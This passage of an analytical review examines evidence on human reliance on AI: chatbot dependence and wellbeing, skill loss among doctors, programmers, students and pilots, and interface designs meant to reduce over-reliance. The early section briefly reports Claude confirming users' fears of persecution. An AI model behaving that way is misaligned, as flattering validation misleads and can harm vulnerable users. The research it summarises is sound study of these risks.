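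The study also provides little evidence about the people most at risk. Participants talked to the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and most showed very little dependence at the start. A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. An average over a thousand ordinary adults could easily hide serious harm, or a large benefit, to a few such users.

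Among the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied that showed at least moderate dependence, about a quarter came from people who seemed to have nobody else to turn to, either because no one was there or because they had rejected other people. Some dismissed therapy or said their family wouldn't help. For these people, a chatbot may have replaced other support or been the only support left. Most people in the vulnerable and dependent groups still had some human help, but it had gaps.

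Some evidence suggests that chatbots comfort people. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even short-term use reduced loneliness, and one in which a chatbot helped prevent suicide. In their own study, loneliness fell slightly over four weeks, though people also socialised slightly less. Because everyone had a chatbot, something else, such as the holidays, could have caused either change.

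A chatbot can also broaden a person's view by disagreeing. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which found that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. That is the opposite of what happened when Claude confirmed users' fears of persecution, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on whether the chatbot gives reasons to doubt as well as sympathy.

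In an acute crisis, however, correcting someone's account may be less urgent than their immediate safety and access to help. Sharma and colleagues argue that a chatbot should put these first, because encouraging a person to work out their own values could do harm if it delayed help.

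## Whether skills fade when AI does the work

Emergency workers say that under stress they fall back on their training, which helps only if they still have the skills they learned. Someone who does badly without an AI may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may have it but give up too soon. To show that AI use makes people lose a skill, researchers have to measure the same people's unaided performance before they start using AI and again after they have used it for a while. They can test whether AI stops people from learning a skill by teaching some beginners with it and others without it. Showing that AI makes people give up requires a measure of effort that depends little on ability, such as how often people skip a problem when there is no penalty for a wrong answer.

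Bainbridge warned mainly about plant operators losing skills they already had. Most chatbot experiments instead test learning or effort, because a participant can fail to learn something, or give up on it, within an hour.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well a doctor does this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

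*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using an AI system in late 2021. The system marked suspected growths on the screen and ran only on some days. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) in the three months before the system arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The true fall is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

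Other changes between the two periods could also have affected the results. The later patients were more often men, who have more adenomas, and slightly younger, which would mean fewer. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which left the centres free to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Perhaps people from the waiting lists had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors looked less carefully. The records don't include how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so whether they hurried is unknown.

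The results from the days with AI make it more plausible that the later patients were different. In the later months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, which is also below the original 28.4%. The doctors may have become worse, with AI only partly making up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. If detection also fell at similar centres that had no AI in those months, that would point to a cause other than AI.

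Three months is also a very short time for a skill to fade. These doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average, so they probably hadn't forgotten how to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues themselves argue that the passage of time did not affect their results, because the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over so short a period. They explain their results by saying that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If that is right, the best-known study of lost skill may be about lost vigilance, which a doctor could recover much more quickly.

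### Later studies of the same question

Two other studies found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found any growth of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

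| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For Poland, the last two columns cover the same months. The less experienced Norwegian doctors kept almost none of their gain once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. In the raw figures they kept more than half, but the three who had found the fewest growths at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 procedures in the last phase, which pulled the average up. Raw figures from a before-and-after study can overstate or understate a change.

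For the experienced Norwegians, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. That range narrowly excludes a fall as large as the main Polish estimate, but not the smaller falls that the Polish data also allow. The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, so the fall may have been mostly in small growths, many of which the Norwegian measure does not count. The Norwegians had also stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors switched between working with and without it, and doctors may search less carefully without the AI when they expect to have it back soon.

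Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas from the start got better even in the rooms without AI, while the others stayed about the same. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the results but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

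*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Doctors in the rooms without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. This harm would occur while doctors use AI, so it would be little evidence of what they can do without it. Differences between the patients could also explain the result, since a large cancer is hard to overlook, although the groups were well matched on what the researchers recorded.

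In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that when AI takes over part of a doctor's job, the doctor's skills shift to other parts. A doctor who no longer scans every frame for growths might pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel, or to judging which growths matter. This is plausible, but if it were happening, something else should have improved while unaided detection fell, and the Polish study found no sign of that. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues say their study is meant to generate hypotheses, and they ask for better trials.

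The clearest case of people losing skills they used at work comes from software without AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A single group of accountants can't show how common this is, but ten years is a more realistic period for forgetting than three months.

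### Programmers learning something new

For beginners, who have no skill to lose yet, the question is whether they learn one while using AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half had access to an assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

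The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, which ran the study, reports a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without it. The AI group was not significantly faster, taking about 23 minutes against 25, partly because some of them spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The AI did help people finish, as all 26 people who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it did not.

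The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned. Programmers also need this skill when an AI writes the code.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
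|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly what people scored without AI, while the 12 in the top three averaged about 33%. This fits the view that the effect depends on the kind of help. The two people with the best average let the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood, which complicates the simplest advice, to write the code oneself.

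But two people is a very small group, and the study didn't assign anyone a way of using the AI. Curious or able programmers may ask more questions and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. The assignment also encouraged shortcuts, because participants received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could. Someone who expected to work with Trio for the next year might have tried harder to understand it. The experiment lasted one sitting, so it can't show whether people who delegated the first tasks would have caught up later.

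### Less time on mathematics problems

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for similar effects among ordinary students over a period of years. They used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems with graph problems, which are much harder to paste into a chatbot. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students, and barely changed for ten- and eleven-year-olds.

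The most likely explanation for students getting through word problems faster while they studied is that many were copying answers from a chatbot. They weren't faster in supervised tests, as they should have been if they had become quicker at solving the problems themselves.

The drop in study time matters only if students also learned less. On supervised placement tests, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same period. If they had previously got 70% of the word problems right, they would now get about 64%, with a plausible range of about 57% to just under 70%. This estimate is based on about 6,700 answers, far fewer than the 3.2 million records of study time.

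On unsupervised tests, the odds of a right answer to a word problem *rose* by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues regard this contrast as strong evidence that AI caused the drop in learning, because a change in the curriculum or the students should have moved both results in the same direction. The contrast certainly suggests that students used AI during unsupervised tests. But a decline in students' reading, unrelated to AI, could have lowered their scores on supervised word problems while chatbots raised their unsupervised scores. The records don't show which students used AI, so the researchers couldn't check whether those students learned less than the others.

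Most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS. Even so, their results agree with those of the Turkish school trial, which did assign the AI at random.

### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people for three experiments on what happens just after people lose access to an AI. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some alone. Those with GPT-5 could get a correct solution just by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, GPT-5 disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do unaided. They could skip any problem, and wrong answers had no penalty, so skipping meant choosing not to try.

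| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people analysed | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions again, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they screened people before the AI was available. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The evidence that people give up more is therefore weaker than the evidence that they do worse.

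Giving up also can't explain all of the lower scores. Each skipped problem accounts for at most one missing right answer, and in each experiment the number of extra skips was only about half the shortfall in right answers. The rest of the shortfall came from people who tried a problem and got it wrong.

In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. The 37 people who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Both of those groups worked alone, so the 12-point difference presumably reflects chance or how people who ignore an AI differ from others. The gap between people who asked for answers and people who never had the AI was also 12 points. The groups had done about equally well on the first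 test, but that test had only three easy problems.

One objection is that the experiments measured the effect of an interruption. People without AI had been working fractions by hand for ten minutes and kept doing so. People with AI had been typing requests and suddenly had to work differently, and they might have stumbled in the same way after losing a calculator. Liu and colleagues partly anticipated this in the second experiment by also giving the people without AI a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen, and removing it at the same point. Both groups then saw a similar change on the screen, but only the people with AI had to change how they worked.

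If interruption explained the effect, the effect should fade as people got back into the task. Three problems are too few to show whether it does, and nobody tested the participants an hour or a day later. flyingpenguin's *Skinner’s AI*, a blog post about the study, adds that people seldom lose an assistant mid-task after getting perfect answers from it. That is a fair criticism of the claim that ten minutes with AI makes people less persistent in general, but it matters less for workers whose AI fails in the middle of a job, because their situation resembles the experiment.

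A difference in practice could also explain the result. People who copied answers had practised less, while the others had just solved, or tried to solve, about a dozen similar problems and seen corrections. The result would then be another case of people not learning, and explaining it would not require a change in their character.

### Surveys and brain recordings

Much of the public worry about AI and thinking comes from weaker evidence. *The impact of generative AI on critical thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about tasks they had done with AI. Those who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about the work, while those who were more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. The study relied on workers' own accounts of their effort on particular tasks and didn't test what they could do unaided. People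 can put less effort into an easy email without losing the ability to think hard.

*AI tools in society* (Gerlich, 2025) found that among 666 people, those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. Using AI might weaken thinking, or people who dislike hard thinking might use AI more. Age could also explain some of the correlation, because the younger participants both used AI more and scored lower. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to measure the same people several times or randomly assign some to use less AI.

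The MIT study *Your brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions and had trouble quoting from essays they had just written. Their trouble quoting is unsurprising, since they hadn't composed much of the text. An easier task also needs less mental activity, as adding with a calculator presumably does, so the weaker connections don't show damage.

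Only the last session gives evidence about lasting effects. Eighteen people came back and swapped conditions, so those who had been using ChatGPT now wrote alone. They still showed weaker connections than people who had written alone throughout, but those people had already practised writing alone several times, which may explain the difference. With about nine people in each group, a few unusual individuals could also change the result. Critics have questioned the sample size and the analysis of the recordings.

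### Pilots and Air France 447

Pilots have used automation for decades, so aviation offers evidence about which skills fade. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. Even pilots who seldom flew by hand could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, though they were a little rusty. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. How well they kept these thinking skills seemed to depend on whether they actively followed the flight while the automation was on.

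However, in their reply to the letters about colonoscopy, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy use of automation weakens manual control. Both results can be true, since a skill can fade noticeably and still be good enough for most flights. But if thinking skills fade first, that is bad news for people who use AI assistants, because they hand over the thinking.

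Pilots usually need these skills when something has already gone wrong. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic at night. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. A stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew never worked out that the aircraft was stalling. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

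The French investigators' 2012 report links the accident at least as much to skills the co-pilots had never acquired as to lost skill, the explanation people often give. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there, so more hours of ordinary manual flying might not have saved them. Surprise and stress made things worse. A person who has to take over has little time to remember a procedure, and is least able to reconstruct one they never practised.

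Losing an AI assistant is usually less urgent than losing the autopilot was on flight 447. A programmer whose chatbot goes down can wait an hour or look something up. The comparison applies best to jobs where the work can't stop, such as surgery or emergency dispatch.

### Which skills are worth keeping

If the AI is usually available, many skills may not be worth practicing. Few people regret being unable to calculate a square root by hand, for example. Van de Sande and colleagues still recommend that hospitals schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. A rough calculation for colonoscopy shows the possible downside of doing this.

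Suppose a centre does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and the AI is out of order for 10 of them. If the 6-point fall in detection in the Polish study were entirely due to lost skill, doctors would find adenomas in 0.6 fewer patients a year. Now suppose the centre switches the AI off for another 100 procedures so that doctors can practise. A review of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raises detection by about 8 points, so doctors would find adenomas in about 8 fewer patients during those procedures. Even if practice completely prevented the loss of skill, it would do far more harm than good.

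The answer changes if unaided skill also matters while the AI is running, for example if a skilled doctor spots growths that the AI fails to mark. Practising without AI would then make up for the detections lost during practice if it raised the detection rate by a little under one percentage point in the remaining 890 procedures. No study described here has measured this effect. Practice would also lead to fewer missed detections if AI helps less in ordinary clinics than in trials, as many observational studies suggest, and practising on a simulator would avoid them entirely.

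The skills people use to direct and check AI are probably more worth keeping than those they need only to replace it when it breaks down. Shen and Tamkin built their quiz on this idea, testing whether people could read code, find faults in it and understand the concepts behind it. They left out questions that required writing code, and they expect remembering exact commands to matter less as AI tools spread.

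Beginners need some skills that experts could safely let go. A calculator can add fractions, but as Liu and colleagues point out, a child who never learns to add them will struggle with algebra. A company can also lose a skill without any employee forgetting it, if the people who learned to work without AI retire and their successors never learn to. The company would have trouble noticing if it measured only assisted work. For example, the programmers who had the AI write everything looked like the best in their group when judged by their output, because they finished first and met few or no errors.

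## Whether interface design can correct reliance

Designers of an AI assistant decide when its advice appears, what comes with it and how certain it sounds. They can easily make users follow the advice less often, for example by requiring an extra click to see it. It is much harder to get users to reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more right advice. A design improves reliance if it raises RSR (how often people keep a right answer when the AI is wrong) without lowering RAIR (how often people who were wrong switch to right advice), or if the gain in one outweighs the loss in the other.

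### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. Doctors used such steps before AI, for example by naming a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions before chatbots were common. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some participants had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

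When the AI was wrong, people who went through a forcing step followed its suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. The first group also found the right ingredient more often (27% against 8%). But people with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing steps prevented less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by bad advice. Results did not differ significantly among the three forcing steps.

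People were about equally accurate across all the meals with a forcing step (57%) and without one (56%). The AI was correct on roughly three-quarters of the meals, so these averages imply that forcing steps lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing steps would make them about four points less accurate overall. This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, but it shows why a step that helps with an unreliable assistant may do harm with a good one.

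The steps also differ in how much time and effort they take. A 30-second delay slows down every answer, including those that needed no second thought. Advice on request takes a click, and confident people can skip the AI altogether. Answering before seeing the AI's advice takes as long as doing the task, which removes much of the reason for having an assistant. Like the radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first, people who answer first may also agree less with the AI, whether its advice is right or wrong.

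Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing steps benefited people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Ibrahim and colleagues note that such people are also more likely to over-rely on AI.

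Tests with chatbots have also given mixed results. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites a study of steps meant to protect people from a chatbot's false statements, such as reading the material first or writing down their own view. It suggests that such steps may sometimes make automation bias worse.

Many assistants now show a plan before they start a long task, so users can check it first. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about what the plan assumed, a second answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none.

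People asked about assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and people asked "what if" questions accepted them most often. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend asking about assumptions. But neither group differed reliably from people who answered no questions, so the experiment doesn't establish that either kind of question helps. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the assumptions questions to less accurate feedback. In that analysis, people also did better on the flawed drafts, while in the raw results they did worse, so the scale may be reversed in one of the analyses.

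### Explanations that expose errors

An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes an error easier to find. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in their maze experiments by drawing the AI's proposed path on the maze. When the AI had chosen the wrong exit, the path ran through a wall. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the chosen exit. They were also more accurate overall, which suggests that they had not simply become suspicious of every suggestion. In the smaller mazes, where people could easily find the exit themselves, the path made no clear difference.

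The explanation did not help when the AI instead gave its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which contained the same information but took much more work to follow through the maze. In a small extra test, the researchers turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong suggestion.

Real software can seldom go that far, because a program that can detect its own error can usually correct it. But software can often make checking faster. For example, a chatbot that summarises a contract could show the exact clause behind each claim, so that a reader can compare the two in seconds.

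Most written explanations contain nothing like the wall in the maze. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw a paragraph supporting the prediction, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

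None of the paragraphs made people more accurate. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. The explanations made people worse at telling when to follow the AI, even though they learned after every answer whether they had been right.

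The extremely persuasive paragraphs also slowed people down. The measured times leave out much of the reading, because each explanation appeared word by word and timing began only after the last word appeared.

These results are compatible with the maze experiments. GPT-4o could write a plausible paragraph about a student's study habits to support either prediction, so the paragraph doesn't show whether the student passed. It gives the reader more reasons to agree with the prediction without making it easier to check.

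Designers can also give only part of an explanation and leave the user to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. People relied on wrong answers less with partial explanations than with none. But according to *AI Watchdog*, showing the complete solution worked even better, which makes sense for tasks where a complete solution is easy to check.

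Links to sources let people check a claim against something the AI did not write. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a chatbot, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. Reading a source takes time, so a link helps most when it leads straight to the relevant passage.

### Warnings, uncertainty and missing answers

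*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three other designs on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 400 people answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had selected so that it was right half the time. The first design added a fixed reminder to verify the information. The second highlighted words the model had given a low probability. The third gave the reasoning but left out the answer.

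| Design | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Reminder to verify | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Answer left out | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting each raised RSR significantly. Both also seem to have lowered RAIR, though those drops could be due to chance. The reminder was the only design that had higher figures for both measures and significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice.

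The earlier example of 100 cases, with 40 chances to accept good advice and 10 to resist bad advice, shows how much the lower RAIR could matter. If these designs changed RAIR and RSR by the same amounts there, the reminder would produce about three more right answers, leaving out the answer would produce about one fewer, and highlighting would produce about four fewer.

In the experiment, no design changed accuracy significantly. One reason may be that Bo and colleagues' RSR also rises when people keep a wrong answer instead of switching to a different wrong one. Only 36% of people's first answers were right, so this probably happened often.

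The results also depended on the task: when people estimated how many objects were in a picture, the reminder no longer gave a clear overall benefit. The third design left out the final calculation, so people had to do it themselves to get the AI's number. With this design, RAIR fell from 0.91 to 0.67 and RSR rose from 0.15 to 0.43, counting any movement towards the AI's number as reliance. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, these people also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who were given the number. The reminder added little time.

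A fixed reminder is easy to add, but its effect may not last. Each participant saw only four questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every day. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also lists a randomised trial titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*.

Stating uncertainty only where it applies should work better than warning about everything. According to *Is That Clear?*, people rely less on a chatbot that expresses doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". That improves decisions only if the chatbot sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. If it hedges every answer, users can't tell which ones to doubt. The highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment has a similar weakness, since a model can give a word low probability simply because several other words would have fit equally well.

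Evidence on uncertainty displays more generally is mixed. Raees and Papangelis list them, along with common kinds of explanation, among the designs that had no effect on appropriate reliance. But Marusich and colleagues cite one of their earlier studies, in which information about a system's uncertainty led to better decisions than its predictions alone.

### Several AI advisers

People who doubt one chatbot can ask another. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on 50 cases. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put the model's reasons into words.

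People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and the typical participant's accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, and people gained nothing from the advice when the five split three to two.

People also treated a unanimous panel of three very differently from a divided one. The table counts following the majority as following the AI.

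| Task | RAIR, all agree | RAIR, one dissents | RSR, all agree | RSR, one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Reoffending | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Dating | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

When one adviser dissented, people resisted wrong advice far more often but also accepted correct advice much less often. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissent reduces the pressure to conform. This is plausible, but they did not randomly assign dissent to cases. The advisers tended to agree on cases where they were accurate, so people had good reason to follow a unanimous panel more.

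Extra advisers also take time. Participants read each explanation and answered a short question about it before seeing the next. Giving the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to reliance or accuracy.

These advisers had similar accuracy but often disagreed on individual cases, because the researchers picked them from a varied set. Several chatbots trained on much the same text may share more of their mistakes, so their agreement would be less informative. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding an AI devil's advocate that challenges the others. But if it objects to every answer, its objections won't indicate which answers are wrong, and people may also reject more good advice.

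### An illustration: 90 seconds per patient

A design that works in an unhurried experiment may take too long to use in a working day. Suppose a triage nurse has 90 seconds (an invented figure) to decide whether each patient needs a doctor now or can wait, and an AI also judges this.

Assessing a patient from scratch takes 60 seconds, reading the AI's advice takes 10, checking that advice against the patient takes 30, and reconsidering a decision after a disagreement takes 20. The nurse working alone and the AI would both be right for 74 of every 100 patients and both wrong for 4. Only the AI would be right for 16, and only the nurse for 6.

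The hospital could use one of three designs:

- **Advice first:** the nurse reads the AI's advice, then checks it against the patient.
- **Own judgement first:** the nurse records a decision, then reads the advice and reconsiders if it differs.
- **Advice only on disagreement:** the nurse records a decision, and the AI's advice appears only if it differs.

Suppose a nurse who sees the AI's advice before deciding avoids 14 of the 16 mistakes they would have made alone, but catches only 2 of the AI's 6 mistakes. A nurse who decides first is more attached to their own answer, so they correct only 11 of their own 16 mistakes but catch 4 of the AI's 6.

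| Design | Seconds if they agree | Seconds if they disagree | Nurse's mistakes avoided | AI's mistakes caught | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 40 | 40 | 14 of 16 | 2 of 6 | 90 |
| Own judgement first | 70 | 90 | 11 of 16 | 4 of 6 | 89 |
| Advice only on disagreement | 60 | 90 | 11 of 16 | 4 of 6 | 89 |

When the nurse decides before seeing the AI's advice, they catch twice as many of its mistakes but get one fewer patient right overall, because they also reject more good advice. This could still be the better design, because leaving someone with a heart attack in the waiting room is much worse than calling a doctor to a sprained ankle. None of the designs corrects the four cases that both the nurse and the AI get wrong.

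Suppose the department gets busier and the nurse has only 60 seconds per patient. Showing the AI's advice first would still fit within that limit. Over 100 patients, having the nurse judge first would overrun by 24 minutes, and showing advice only when the AI disagrees with the nurse would overrun by 11. A nurse who had to keep to the limit would have no time to read the advice after making their own assessment, so the last two designs would in effect leave them working alone.

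Showing advice only when the software disagrees with the nurse saves time, but when no advice appears, the nurse can't tell whether the software agrees or has crashed. The nurse would also be interrupted 22 times per 100 patients, and *Who Does What?* notes that physicians can develop "alert fatigue". In this example, 16 of the 22 alerts would be right, which should give the nurse a reason to keep reading them. If most were false alarms, the nurse would soon learn to dismiss them.

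Some experimental evidence suggests that showing the AI's advice first works best under time pressure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports that in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, hurried people answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's advice before making their own decision. But Hou and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on an AI when they have had little time to look at the problem first, and follow it less blindly when they have enough time after seeing its advice. A hospital that shows advice first for speed should therefore protect the 30 seconds for checking. If managers cut this to 10 seconds, the nurse will only have time to read the advice and accept it.

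### Interfaces that adapt

An interface could adapt to the situation. In a quiet hour, the triage software might collect the nurse's judgement before showing its advice, then switch to showing advice first as the queue grew. The switch would depend only on the number of patients waiting, so nobody would have to monitor the nurse. The drawback is that the software would drop the extra check when the nurse was busiest.

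Detecting over-reliance requires more information than a user's habits provide. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, 77 people worked on quizzes, summaries and travel plans with a chatbot that sometimes gave them plausible false information. Those who accepted more of the false information tended to paste in whole paragraphs, skip reading the task properly and return to the chatbot whenever they met a problem. Software could detect these habits and suggest checking the answer, but it might also interrupt someone who had read the paragraph carefully before pasting it.

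In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) recorded every keystroke and mouse action of 40 programmers, along with screenshots, as they built web applications with AI tools of their choice. An AI model then estimated how many steps the same work would have taken without those tools. The score is the estimated share of steps saved. It averaged 0.45 for programmers with a one-hour limit and 0.31 for those with four hours, so those with less time handed over more of the work.

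Programmers with higher scores generally understood their finished code less well. But some with fairly high scores understood it well, because they had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task. An interface that intervened whenever the score was high would hinder these programmers. It would also need a continuous record of the user's screen, which an employer could use to judge staff or an attacker could steal.

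Distress is even harder to detect. Xu and colleagues propose measuring mental effort from eye movements, pupil size and blood flow in the brain, because eye movements alone can't distinguish hard thinking from confusion. A chatbot could look for signs of distress without sensors, because users often describe their troubles in their messages. But the company running it would then be classifying people's mental states from private conversations, and people who knew this might hide how they felt.

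Even if an interface could detect distress perfectly, its designer would still have to know what to change. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) describes a system that adjusts the time pressure it shows to people answering mathematics questions. Pressure can sharpen their focus, but too much causes anxiety and errors. Similarly, a forcing step might help a distressed person slow down, or it might overload someone already struggling to keep track of the problem. Hou and colleagues note that stress can lead people to reject correct solutions, and a forcing step could make that worse. None of the studies described here tested an interface that adapts to distress.

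### Designs that people dislike

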